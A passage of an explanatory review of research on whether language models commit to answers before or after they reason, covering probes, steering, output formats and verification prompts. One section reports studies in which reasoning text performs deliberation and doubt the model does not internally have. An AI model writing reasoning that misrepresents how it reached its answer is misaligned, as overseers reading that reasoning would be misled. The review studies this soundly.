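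Studies of graders' scores disagree about whether the score or the explanation should come first. *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024) found that giving the analysis first did better on 85 percent of its measures. When the rating came first, it didn't always match the reasons that followed. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found the opposite with the open model OLMo 2 32B, whose scores agreed better with human annotations when they came before the explanation. Scoring first also let the researchers skip the explanation, which cut the output from about 150 tokens per judgment to 10.

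*A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) points out that if a grader rates first and explains second, stopping it after the rating leaves the same kind of output as asking for a score alone. The prompts still differ, however, and Sin and colleagues' results suggest that asking for an explanation can change the answer even if the model never writes one. The shortened version may therefore still benefit from the request.

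### Which answer the test records

The size of an order effect also depends on how a test gets the model's answers. Many multiple-choice tests compare the model's probabilities for "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token and record the most probable letter, without letting the model write a response.

Recording the answer letter with the highest first-token probability works badly if the model wouldn't have started with a letter. Suppose the first token has a 90 percent chance of being "Sure", 4 percent of being "C" and 3 percent of being "A". The test records C, but if the model had been left to write, it would probably have begun with "Sure" and might then have chosen A. That wouldn't be a change of answer, because the model would never have given C.

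*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the most probable first letter with the answer in the full response for six chat models, using a trained classifier to read the responses. On opinion questions, the two disagreed in up to 66.2 percent of cases for Llama 2 7B, partly because the model often refused to answer. On MMLU, they disagreed in 51.4 percent of cases, and the same model scored 41.0 percent when judged by its text and 34.9 percent when judged by its first token.

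Two ways of reading a model's answer can give similar accuracies but disagree on many questions, just as the two orders can. An early version of Mistral 7B scored 52.0 percent when its answers were read from the text and 51.2 percent when they were read from the first token, but the two methods recorded different answers to 15.1 percent of the questions.

First-token scoring can also overrate a model. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's section on moral scenarios, so it failed that section when judged by its text. The first-token method still recorded answers, even though the model's text contained none.

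Telling models to begin with a single letter reduced the mismatch for most of them but didn't remove it. Showing them an example of the format could make it worse. When the example ended in "Answer: C", the first-token method recorded C for about 85 percent of the opinion questions put to Llama 2 70B. The answers in its full responses were spread much more evenly.

The answers in the text were also more stable. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the options, these answers changed less than the first-token answers in five of the six models. *Look at the Text* (2024) found the same when altering the prompts in other ways. The two kinds of answer were about equally stable only for a Mistral model, whose first token usually matched its text.

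Reading the full response creates a different problem when reasoning comes first, because the model can reach its length limit before it answers. When Hoque and Hossain repeated their image test with another model, 16 of its 500 reasoning-first responses ended without an answer, while every answer-first response had one. If a test counts missing answers as errors, reasoning first will look worse than it is. In this case, leaving out the unfinished responses lowered the reasoning-first error rate only from 9.8 to 9.3 percent.

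## Do models that reason first still decide early?

A prompt can make a model write its reasons before its verdict, but the model may already favour one answer when it starts to reason, and the reasoning may do little more than lead up to it. To detect this before the answer appears in the text, researchers can interrupt the model and make it answer, calculate which verdict it is most likely to give, or read its internal activity. In each case they are looking for commitment, the point after which the answer no longer changes.

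### Interrupting the reasoning

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, used a method called forced answer completion. A reasoning model first answers a question normally, and the researchers divide its reasoning into n sentences. They then give the model the question with only the first i sentences, add the marker that ends the reasoning and the opening of an answer, and record the answer Aᵢ. Repeating this after every sentence gives a series A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer with no reasoning at all. The last change comes just after position

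t* = max { i : Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁ }

If the answers are C, C, B, B, D, D, D, then t* is 3. The fourth sentence changed the answer to D, and the fifth and sixth left it unchanged. If the answer never changes, t* is −1 by convention.

The small open model Qwen3-4B changed its answer on an average of only 32 percent of questions across four kinds of task. After the last change, it wrote another 760 tokens on average. The results varied widely between tasks.

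| Task (Qwen3-4B) | Answer never changed | Tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 97.7% | 647 |
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 555 |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 148 |
| Maths with a numeric answer | 19.4% | 847 |

The model changed its initial answer on four out of five maths problems. But when choosing a tool, it almost always ended up with the one it would have chosen before reasoning.

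The table counts every change, including those the model soon reversed. The headline figures seem to come from smoothed results, which count a new answer only if it lasts for several sentences. Without smoothing, the average is about 550 tokens, and the answer changes on 37 to 43 percent of questions, depending on how the tasks are weighted. The token counts also appear to leave out questions on which the answer never changed. If those questions were included, nearly all the reasoning about tools would count as coming after the decision, but the reported share is 41 percent.

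The pattern persisted on harder tests, including GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and the 2026 AIME. On these tests, between 32 and 67 percent of the reasoning came after the last change.

Text after the model's last change of answer isn't necessarily wasted, because the model can't know beforehand that a check will confirm its answer. A fairer test is to stop the model early without knowing how the full reasoning would have ended. Datta and colleagues trained a probe to decide when to stop, which saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than 2 percent. On maths, saving 1,000 tokens lowered accuracy by about 4 percent.

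Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used similar interruptions to find out how suddenly a model settles on its answer. If pᵢ is the probability the model gives its preferred answer after sentence i, the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

i* = argmaxᵢ (pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁)

Every series has a largest rise, so defining the boundary this way doesn't by itself show that models decide at a single moment. The size of the rise is better evidence. In the open model gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4 26B often reached it after 13 to 23 percent of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 percent.

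To test whether the text after the boundary matters, the researchers altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to the 2025 AIME. The model kept its answer in 61 percent of runs when they changed a fifth of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95 percent when they changed a fifth of those after it. When they changed half the numbers, it kept its answer in 27 and 72 percent of runs, respectively.

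The comparison is slightly uneven, because the model still had its intact earlier reasoning when the later numbers were wrong, but had no later text to fall back on when the earlier numbers were wrong. Scalena and colleagues call the later reasoning "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the answer without influencing it. That is too strong, since making half the numbers in the later reasoning wrong can change 28 percent of the answers.

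The study also left out every problem that the model solved without reasoning, and every one where reasoning raised its confidence in the right answer by less than 0.5. Its results therefore don't show how often reasoning matters. They do show that where reasoning helps, most of the benefit comes from the part before the boundary. On many problems, gpt-oss-20b was confident of one or more other answers before it settled on its final one. Its reasoning on those problems averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 on the rest.

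### Weighing yes against no

An interruption yields one answer even if the model is torn between two. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, calculated how strongly a model leaned towards each verdict at every token. They began with a possible ending y, such as a line that gives the verdict as "yes", and added up the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities:

S(y | ξ) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | ξ, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

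Here ξ is the model's state after the text so far. If several phrasings express the same verdict, the method adds their probabilities together before taking the logarithm. The model's leaning is the difference between the two scores, known as the log-odds:

δ = S(yes | ξ) − S(no | ξ)

A positive δ favours "yes" and a negative one favours "no". At δ = 2, "yes" has 88 percent of the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

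Under greedy decoding, a model left to finish writing from any point in its own text would write the same continuation again and reach the same verdict, even if it was almost undecided at that point. Letting it finish from each point, though seemingly simpler, therefore wouldn't show when it decided.

The researchers counted the model as committed from the first token at which δ favoured the eventual verdict by at least 2 and did not switch sides afterwards. The lead is the number of tokens between that point and the point where a program reading the text can identify the verdict.

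They tested an ordinary chat version of Qwen3-4B on sums. In one task, the model had to say whether the sum of four numbers was even, in five lines ending with the verdict. The verdict appeared after 41 to 54 tokens, and the model committed to it an average of 17 to 20 tokens earlier, depending on the wording. So it usually committed a little past the halfway point. In another task, it had to say whether one sum was greater than another. There the verdict appeared after about 37 tokens and the model committed 31 tokens earlier, almost as soon as it began.

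The model got every question about even numbers right but only 84 percent of the comparisons. The figures don't support early commitment as the cause of these errors. The model committed to eight of its wrong answers, with an average lead of 19 tokens, which is later than usual.

Some of the lead may also come from the format. A model that has worked out a sum still has to write the rest of the line and the word "Verdict" before it can give the result. When the researchers used templates that made the start of the verdict easier to detect, the lead was shorter, but still positive. They don't claim that the written reasoning is false. A person who finishes a calculation a line before writing the conclusion also has a lead.

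### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the answer even earlier, at the colon that ends "Let's think step by step:". They gave four kinds of two-way question to five small chat models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. For each model and task, they averaged the internal activity at the colon over the questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference:

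w = μ_yes − μ_no

For each new question, the probe measures how closely the model's activity points in the direction w. The researchers scored the probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen "yes" question above a randomly chosen "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The table compares the probes' scores with how much Gemma 2 9B, the largest of the models, gained from reasoning.

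| Task | Probe AUC, five models | Gemma 2 9B, no reasoning | Gemma 2 9B, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 87.4% | 87.8% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.993–0.998 | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| Judging statements about sport | 0.808–0.961 | 77.8% | 89.0% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 65.4% | 89.6% |

A probe could predict an answer without having found anything the model uses. Cox and colleagues therefore added a multiple of w to the model's activity while it was writing, a technique called steering:

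x′ = x + αw

The number α sets the strength and direction of the push. Steering along w often reversed the answer, and did so more often than an equally large push in a random direction.

Steering also changed the explanations. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported the answer it was being pushed towards. In other cases, the model stated the facts correctly but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. A model that opens with a wrong answer can likewise support it with invented facts or contradict it.

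In this experiment, the push continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have partly affected the choice of "A" or "B" directly rather than through an earlier decision.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, ran a similar experiment on two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which had to decide whether to call a tool, such as a program that looks up the weather. Before the first reasoning token, their probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.90 on both models and both test sets. The predictions got worse early in the reasoning but recovered by the end. The early and late predictions agreed more than 80 percent of the time.

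At the strongest setting, steering reversed between 11 and 79 percent of the decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction of the push. A push taken from an unrelated true/false task reversed none. In one example, the user asked for the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. Qwen normally explained that it couldn't play music. When steered, it reasoned that it should use the tool and set the volume to 100.

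Tool choices may be unusually easy to make early, because the prompt lists the tools and it is often immediately clear whether one fits. That would also explain why Qwen3-4B's choice of tool almost never changed when Datta and colleagues interrupted it.

A probe can also detect something other than the answer. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) used a probe to predict from Qwen3-8B's first four reasoning tokens whether it would solve a maths problem, with an AUC of 0.84. The probe predicted success rather than the number the model would give, and it could have done so partly by detecting hard problems. The AUC was lower among easy problems alone (0.77) and hard problems alone (0.72), which suggests that the probe did rely partly on difficulty. David also stopped every response after 512 tokens, so for some problems the probe may have predicted whether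 the model would finish within that limit.

### The car-wash question

A user wants to wash a car, mentions that the car wash is 100 metres away, and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but many models recommend walking.

In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B the question 210 times under five sets of standing instructions, with thinking switched on in half of the runs. Qwen recommended walking in 194 runs and driving, the correct answer, in 10. It made no recommendation in the other 6. Depending on the instructions, 85 to 100 percent of the sampled answers were "walk", and this range was the same with or without thinking. Thinking helped slightly, as nine of the ten correct answers came from the 105 runs that used it.

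At first, thinking had seemed to help much more. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the share of "walk" answers in thinking mode was between 45 and 95 percent. But 31 of the responses had stopped mid-thought, so they had no answer that could be counted as wrong. When Jo raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, the improvement disappeared. In Hoque and Hossain's image test, unfinished responses instead made reasoning look worse.

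In one typical run, Qwen compared walking speed, weather and effort. It briefly considered that the car might already be near the car wash, but did not establish where the car was. The reasoning was orderly but answered a different question, about the best way for a person to travel 100 metres.

To test whether Qwen had already settled on walking, Jo used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. Jo gave the oracle Qwen's activity from just before the recommendation and asked whether Qwen would say "walk" or "drive". It answered "walk" for 15 of 22 runs, compared with 4 of 23 readings from unrelated text.

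The oracle also answered "walk" for five of the six runs in which Qwen then recommended driving. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it. But the oracle gave these answers immediately before Qwen recommended driving, so they could equally mean that the oracle failed to detect Qwen's decision.

The oracle's accuracy also depended on how the question was worded. As a check, Jo gave it activity from the recommendation itself in 16 runs that ended in "walk". It identified the answer in 11 of them when the question named both options, but in only 2 when asked an open question about what the model would answer.

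These results come from one question and one small model, and some stronger models have done better. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model the question ten times, with the car wash 50 metres away. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Grok-4 were right every time. GPT-5 was right seven times, while the later GPT-5.2 and 32 other models were never right. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite is a small, cheap model, so general ability can't fully explain the differences.

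When Wunderlich had 10,000 people answer the question, 71.5 percent chose to drive, so most of them understood it as intended. The question did mislead some of them, and IBM notes in an article on the viral challenge that some people have defended the models by calling it unclear.

A correct answer doesn't always show that a model has taken into account that the car must be at the car wash. Perplexity's Sonar models first recommended driving because walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested this more carefully by varying the distance and comparing the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop. If a model takes into account that the car must be there, distance shouldn't affect its answer about the car wash. Distance affected the answers of all seven models, in much the same way as for the coffee shop. Needing the car only made them more likely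 to recommend driving, by roughly the same amount at every distance.

GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving to a car wash 100 metres away, but in Wunderlich's test, where the car wash was 50 metres away, it chose driving in only one run out of ten. The two tests differed in other ways, but we would expect this result if the model was mostly weighing the distance.

Models also fail similar questions. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that couldn't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes, and added numbers that could prompt a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models, refusing and explaining the problem in 54.8 percent of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5 percent, and eight models did so in less than 30 percent. The researchers kept requests that had already made a strong model fail, so these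 figures don't estimate how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use.

Some models identified the problem but continued anyway, as GLM-5.1 did in 44 percent of all cases. When Wu and colleagues later asked about the relevant fact without the misleading task, models often answered correctly.

Changing the instructions can also help a model use what it knows. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, had earlier tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the car-wash question. Without instructions, it got the answer wrong in all 20 runs. When prompted to set out the situation and the task before the action and the result, it was right 85 percent of the time. With the same structure, Qwen3-8B wrongly recommended walking in every run. Stating the task seems to help only if the model then works out what the task requires.

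Even in Claude, the effect depended on the rest of the prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 runs when the prompt contained only this structure. When the structure was part of a long prompt like those used in commercial products, the model was right in 0 to 30 percent of runs.

### Does an early answer make the reasoning empty?

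When a model has an answer before it starts to reason, the reasoning may be only for show. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Theater* that this depends on the question. They studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and compared three ways of predicting the final answer partway through the reasoning: a probe, forced answering, and a separate language model that could only read the text.

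On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, while the model reading the text needed much more of the reasoning to become accurate. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved together. The mismatch is the difference between how quickly the probe and the text reader improved. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions, its text reflected its internal state less closely than DeepSeek-R1's did.

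One MMLU question asked what people meant by "New World Order". Before DeepSeek-R1 began reasoning, the probe predicted its answer with more than 90 percent confidence. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through the four options three times while the probe's reading stayed the same.

An early answer to a question like this is unsurprising, because a model that has learned the term has nothing to work out. In smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, the probes were less accurate at the start on the same questions, presumably because those models had learned fewer of the answers. Similarly, Cox and colleagues found that their probes did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy by 24 points. Reasoning would not have produced that gain if the answers had already been settled.

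Reasoning text can mislead even when the question is easy, because it reads as if the model were still deciding and may express doubt the model doesn't have. This is a good reason not to treat the text as a record of when the model decided, but it doesn't show that reasoning is useless on questions that need it.

An answer that a probe can read early may still change. When DeepSeek-R1 was working out what a line of code prints in Python 3, the probe at first predicted the Python 2 answer, with confidence rising to 90 percent. At the 38th step, the model identified the difference between the versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer.

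Cox and colleagues found something similar when they replaced the reasoning in their small models. Swapping it for an ellipsis changed no more than 20 percent of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they inserted misleading reasoning about anachronisms, every model changed more than half of its answers, even though the probes had predicted the original answers almost perfectly.

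However, the models didn't write the misleading reasoning themselves. When they wrote their own reasoning on that task, it seldom overturned their first inclination, or the probes could not have been so accurate. For questions about anachronisms, it is fair to say that the models normally decide early, even if they are capable of doing otherwise.

Steering experiments support the idea of empty reasoning less than they may seem to. Even at the strongest setting, steering in *Therefore I am. I Think* left between 21 and 89 percent of tool decisions unchanged. Cox and colleagues had little success steering a reasoning model, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues could shift δ without reliably changing the verdict. These failures are weak evidence by themselves, since the researchers may have chosen a poor steering direction or steered too weakly.

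On one test in the tool study, steering Qwen3-4B towards calling a tool changed 62 percent of its decisions with reasoning and 29 percent without. Steering it away from calling a tool changed 49 percent with reasoning and 18 percent without. If the reasoning had no influence on the decision, switching it on shouldn't have made steering more effective. Steering may first change what the model writes, and that text may then change the decision. Steering may also work better because a longer response gives it more tokens to act on.

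Expressions of doubt provide another test, because if they were only for show, they should be as common when the model is certain as when it isn't. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses by DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90 percent throughout. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and reversals made up 2.0 percent of the steps in those responses and 4.5 percent in the others. Boppana and colleagues write that such moments occur "almost exclusively" when the model's internal confidence shifts a lot, but a ratio of about two to one is much weaker evidence than that claim suggests. They also found that the doubt didn't consistently appear in the text before or after the probe's reading changed.

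Some expressions of doubt evidently come too late to affect the answer. Scalena and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b often hedged and rechecked its work on maths problems after the commitment boundary, when its answer had already stabilised.

The amount of reasoning a model can skip gives a rough idea of how much it needed. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95 percent, they saved 68 percent of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97 percent of its performance. On GPQA-Diamond, they had to lower the threshold to 80 percent to save half the tokens with the same loss in performance. So even on hard questions, the model often wrote much more than it needed, but it could not have answered them equally well from the start.

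## What can prompts, output formats and decoding change?

To address early verdicts without retraining a model, developers can change the order in which it writes, have it check an answer, or change how the decoding procedure picks tokens.

### The order of the fields

Programs that use a language model often need its answer in a fixed form, usually JSON, a text format that gives each piece of data a name. A developer might request a record with one field called "answer" and another called "reasoning". The model writes the record from left to right, so if "answer" comes first, it has to fill in the answer before it has written any reasoning.

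The developer can enforce the format with constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break it. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, write the rule as

p′(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ∝ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) · 1[yₜ is valid]

The last factor is 1 for a token the format allows and 0 for any other, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a model would begin with "Let" 90 percent of the time, "No" 6 percent and "Yes" 4 percent. If the format allows only "No" and "Yes", their probabilities become 60 and 40 percent, so the model gives a verdict where it would usually have started reasoning.

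A verdict taken from a model's first token can be close to meaningless. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) studied models that judge which of two responses is better. Three Qwen3 judges didn't begin with a verdict on 12 to 49 percent of the pairs. When the researchers took a verdict from the first token anyway, the judges nearly always chose whichever response came first. Swapping the two responses changed the winner in 89.7 percent of these cases, compared with 47.5 percent when the judges could write before choosing. Even among judgments that did begin with a verdict, up to 5.5 percent named one response and then argued for the other.

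OpenAI's *Prompt generation* contains the instructions for a tool that writes prompts for developers. The instructions tell the tool to put conclusions last, to reverse the order in any example where the reasoning follows the conclusion, and to "NEVER START EXAMPLES WITH CONCLUSIONS!"

Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs*, gave GPT-4o the same reasoning questions with the "reasoning" field either before or after the "answer" field. Over three runs, the model got 46.67 percent right with "reasoning" first and 33.33 percent with "answer" first. The test was small, and each figure is uncertain by about 11 points, but a question-by-question comparison still favoured reasoning first. The sample question that Castillo quotes also tells the model to think step by step and then answer, so the answer-first format contradicted that instruction.

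The order can also change by accident. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that with JSON mode on, a setting that guarantees valid JSON, GPT-3.5 Turbo did badly at joining the last letters of several words. The model put the answer before the reason in every JSON-mode response.

*The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs* (Castillo, 2024) traced a similar problem to Google's software, which sorted the fields alphabetically and so put "answer" before "reasoning". Renaming "answer" to "solution" restored the intended order. With an enforced format, Gemini 1.5 Flash then scored 93.0 percent on the GSM8K word problems, compared with the 47.8 percent Tam and colleagues had measured. Castillo had also improved the prompts, but that can't explain much of the gain, because scores without any format rose only from 89.3 to 93.7 percent. Gemini 2.5 and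 later models now keep the developer's order, according to Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*.

More recent models still benefit from a place to reason. In *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (Lin, 2026), models sorted 48 short workplace messages by whether the conclusion came before the reason, came after it, had no reason, or was only implied. The categories had invented names, so the models had to rely on the definitions. Adding a reasoning field before the label raised accuracy from 77 to 98 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 54 to 78 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 82 to 99 percent even though its own reasoning mode was already on. Lin compared outputs with and without a reasoning field, so these gains don't measure the effect of order alone.

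The names and descriptions of fields also affect accuracy. When Lin put wrong definitions in the field descriptions and correct ones in the prompt, Haiku's accuracy fell from 52.5 to 7 percent. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) reports that changing only the field names can noticeably change accuracy on GSM8K. If a developer reorders the fields and also renames "answer" to "solution", the new name may therefore affect accuracy too.

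Reasoning first isn't best for every record. Tam and colleagues found that JSON mode did well on classification tasks, perhaps because it limited the possible answers. It considerably raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on a task that involved choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases. Results for graders are again mixed. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges became less consistent when they had to give a verdict without reasoning. But *SAS-Bench* (2025), a test of grading short exam answers, put the overall score first because models tended to inflate it after scoring each step.

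### Style instructions that bring the verdict forward

A prompt can lead a model to give its verdict early without mentioning order. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* attributes Claude Sonnet 4.6's failure on the car-wash question under a long commercial prompt to instructions such as "Lead with specifics". One response began "Short answer: Walk." and then went through the situation and the task, correctly noting that the car had to be at the car wash.

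That response is a clear "yes but no" answer, but it wasn't typical. The model failed to recommend driving in 34 of the 40 runs with the long prompt, and it mentioned that the car had to be there in only five of those. The early verdict may have kept the model from considering this in the other 29, but the prompt also included more than 60 lines on other matters, and the experiment didn't test removing only the style instructions.

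### When the reasoning has to fit the format

Putting the reasoning field first lets the model reason before it answers, but the model must still reason in the required format. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) tested how much this hurts performance on 100 hard competition problems. One prompt asked for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Another asked for a long JSON record with fields for the known values, the approach, the steps and, finally, the answer. A third let the model reason freely and then convert its solution to JSON.

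| Model | Free reasoning | Reasoning inside JSON | Free reasoning, then JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.0% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 54.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 42.0% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.6% | 37.4% | 56.7% |

The answer came last in all three formats, so answering early can't explain the losses. Haiku often reached its length limit before it finished the record. GPT-4o mini lost just as much accuracy when Fan quadrupled the limit, which suggests it had trouble solving the problem and filling in the record at the same time. Stronger models can lose accuracy on harder problems too, although the evidence is thin. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2 to 91.0 percent on AIME problems, a difference of seven out of 133.

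The worst result came from forced function calling, a mode in which the model must respond with a command for another program. GPT-4o mini wrote only the command, with no reasoning before it, and solved 10 percent of the problems, compared with 60 percent when it could write freely. When Fan made the function optional, the model used it in only 8 of 100 responses and solved 57 percent.

Lee and colleagues found smaller accuracy losses with simpler records that had only two fields, reasoning and answer. All six open models they tested lost accuracy on average, mostly from asking for a format rather than from blocking tokens. Seventy-one percent of the structured responses were shorter than the free ones, so the models may have lost accuracy partly because they reasoned less. Three newer closed models, including Haiku 4.5, lost little or nothing, so Haiku 4.5's large loss in Fan's test probably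 came from the long record and the length limit.

An output format occasionally helps by delaying the answer. On logic puzzles, the open model Nemotron 3 Nano tended to start by filling in a table of the solution before working through the clues. A JSON format with a reasoning field made it work through the clues first, and its accuracy rose.

### Hidden drafts

Readers usually want the verdict first, while the model does better if it writes the verdict last. A hidden draft allows both. The model writes its reasoning, then the verdict, then a short explanation, and the software shows the reader only the last two. If d is the draft, v the verdict and r the visible reasons, the probability of the whole response is

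p(d | x) · p(v | x, d) · p(r | x, d, v)

The visible reply opens with v, as in an answer-first response, but now the verdict can draw on the draft. Reasoning models work this way by default. Developers can do something similar with an ordinary model, as OpenAI does in a tool that edits prompts. The model first analyses the old prompt in a marked section, including whether the prompt puts reasoning before or after the conclusion, and the software removes that section from the final response. A JSON record is even simpler to handle, because a program can display the answer field above the reasoning field regardless of which the model wrote first.

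The reader has to wait for the draft, though. Wu and Yao (2025), in *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, found that the small GPT-5 models used roughly ten times as many tokens for hidden reasoning as for the visible response on maths and science questions. At that ratio and 100 tokens per second, the reader would wait about 20 seconds for a 200-token reply to begin, and the reply would then take two seconds to write. The developer also pays for the hidden tokens. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* describes reasoning models as generally slower and more expensive than the company's other models.

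Lee and colleagues compared a hidden draft with two separate requests, the first for a free answer and the second to put that answer into the required format. They made 72 comparisons across models, tasks and formats. The hidden draft improved accuracy significantly in 43 and lowered it in 11. Using two requests improved accuracy in 42 and lowered it in 2, but roughly doubled the number of tokens.

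If a model already reasons in a hidden draft, asking it for visible steps as well is probably unnecessary. The Decoder reported that OpenAI advises users not to tell its o-series reasoning models to "think step by step".

### Checking a draft

Another approach is to let the model answer first and then check the answer before anyone sees it. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced an early version with four steps. For one of the prime numbers in the snowballing experiment, they might look like this:

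1. The model drafts a response: 9677 is not prime, because 13 × 745 = 9677.
2. It writes questions that would test the draft, such as whether 13 is a factor of 9677.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It revises the draft to agree with the answers.

The third step has several versions. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers together, with the draft still in the prompt. The two-step version answers the questions in a new prompt that leaves out the draft, and the factored version gives each question its own prompt. Leaving out the draft should help the model catch its errors, because GPT-4 defended 13 × 745 in its original response but rejected 13 as a factor in a new session.

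However, removing a bad reason doesn't establish the right answer. Knowing that 13 is not a factor of 9677 doesn't show that the number is prime, so a careless revision could keep the "no" and substitute another false pair of factors.

The check also relies on the model's own knowledge. GPT-4 repeated its mistake about Senator Willis Smith's college when asked separately, so a verification question would have confirmed the mistake. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes the same criticism and proposes looking up outside information as well.

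### Testing a candidate before solving

Wu and Yao's prompt gives the model a possible answer, asks it to check whether that answer is correct, and then asks it to think step by step and find the answer. The possible answer can be a random guess. They used "1" for every maths problem and a random option for multiple-choice questions.

They illustrate this with a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? The tempting answer is 10 cents. If the model has to test the candidate "1" first, it calculates that a ball costing $1.00 would mean a bat costing $2.00 and a total of $3.00. The candidate fails, but the test puts both conditions of the puzzle into the text. The model can then combine them as b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10 and find that the ball costs 5 cents.

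On average, this beat ordinary step-by-step prompting across eight open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, with larger gains in maths than in graduate-level science. It used 46 percent more tokens on GSM8K, 37 percent more on MATH-500 and 22 percent more on the science questions. Changing the trivial candidate, for example from "1" to "2025", made little difference, so the benefit seems to come from the checking. Supplying the correct answer as the candidate helped much more, but that isn't possible when the answer is unknown.

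Wu and Yao also report that Gemini 3 Pro scored a record 94.9 percent on GPQA-Diamond with the method, making about 30 percent fewer errors than without it. The test has only 198 questions, so that is about 10 errors instead of 14 or 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The proof that verifying a candidate answer first can't lower the chance of a correct answer assumes that checking a wrong candidate reveals a condition the model had missed, and that the model then follows it. In practice, when models verified first, they failed some problems they had solved with ordinary prompting. This was especially common with the smaller models.

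### A candidate and a verdict

A model can test a supplied candidate answer, even a probably wrong one, without snowballing, because a candidate and a verdict lead to different continuations. After "No, 9677 is not prime", the natural next sentence gives a reason. Wu and Yao's maths prompt says that the guess may be wrong and starts the model's response with "If the answer 1 is correct,". The natural next step is to work out what would follow, and the model can then report that the guess fails without contradicting anything it has written.

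The candidate answer also comes from the user, and in Tsui's experiment models corrected a user's errors more readily than their own. But the evidence on whether it matters who made the guess is mixed, so the wording of the request may matter more.

Wu and Yao extended the method to tasks such as programming, where "1" is no use as a candidate. The model first solves the problem, then receives that solution as a candidate, without the reasoning behind it. They compared this with self-correction, in which the model also sees its earlier reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B solved 81.1 percent of the problems in one programming test at the first attempt, 85.9 percent after self-correction and 90.2 percent after checking the solution alone. On a second test, self-correction lowered its score from 56.8 to 56.2 percent, while checking the solution alone raised it to 61.5 percent. Leaving out the old reasoning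 probably makes it easier for the model to start afresh.

The method may add less on yes/no questions, which none of these tests used. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, testing the candidate "1" is an easy calculation that prepares the model for the harder one. But to test the candidate "no" for whether 9677 is prime, the model has to solve the whole problem.

### The likeliest word and the likeliest response

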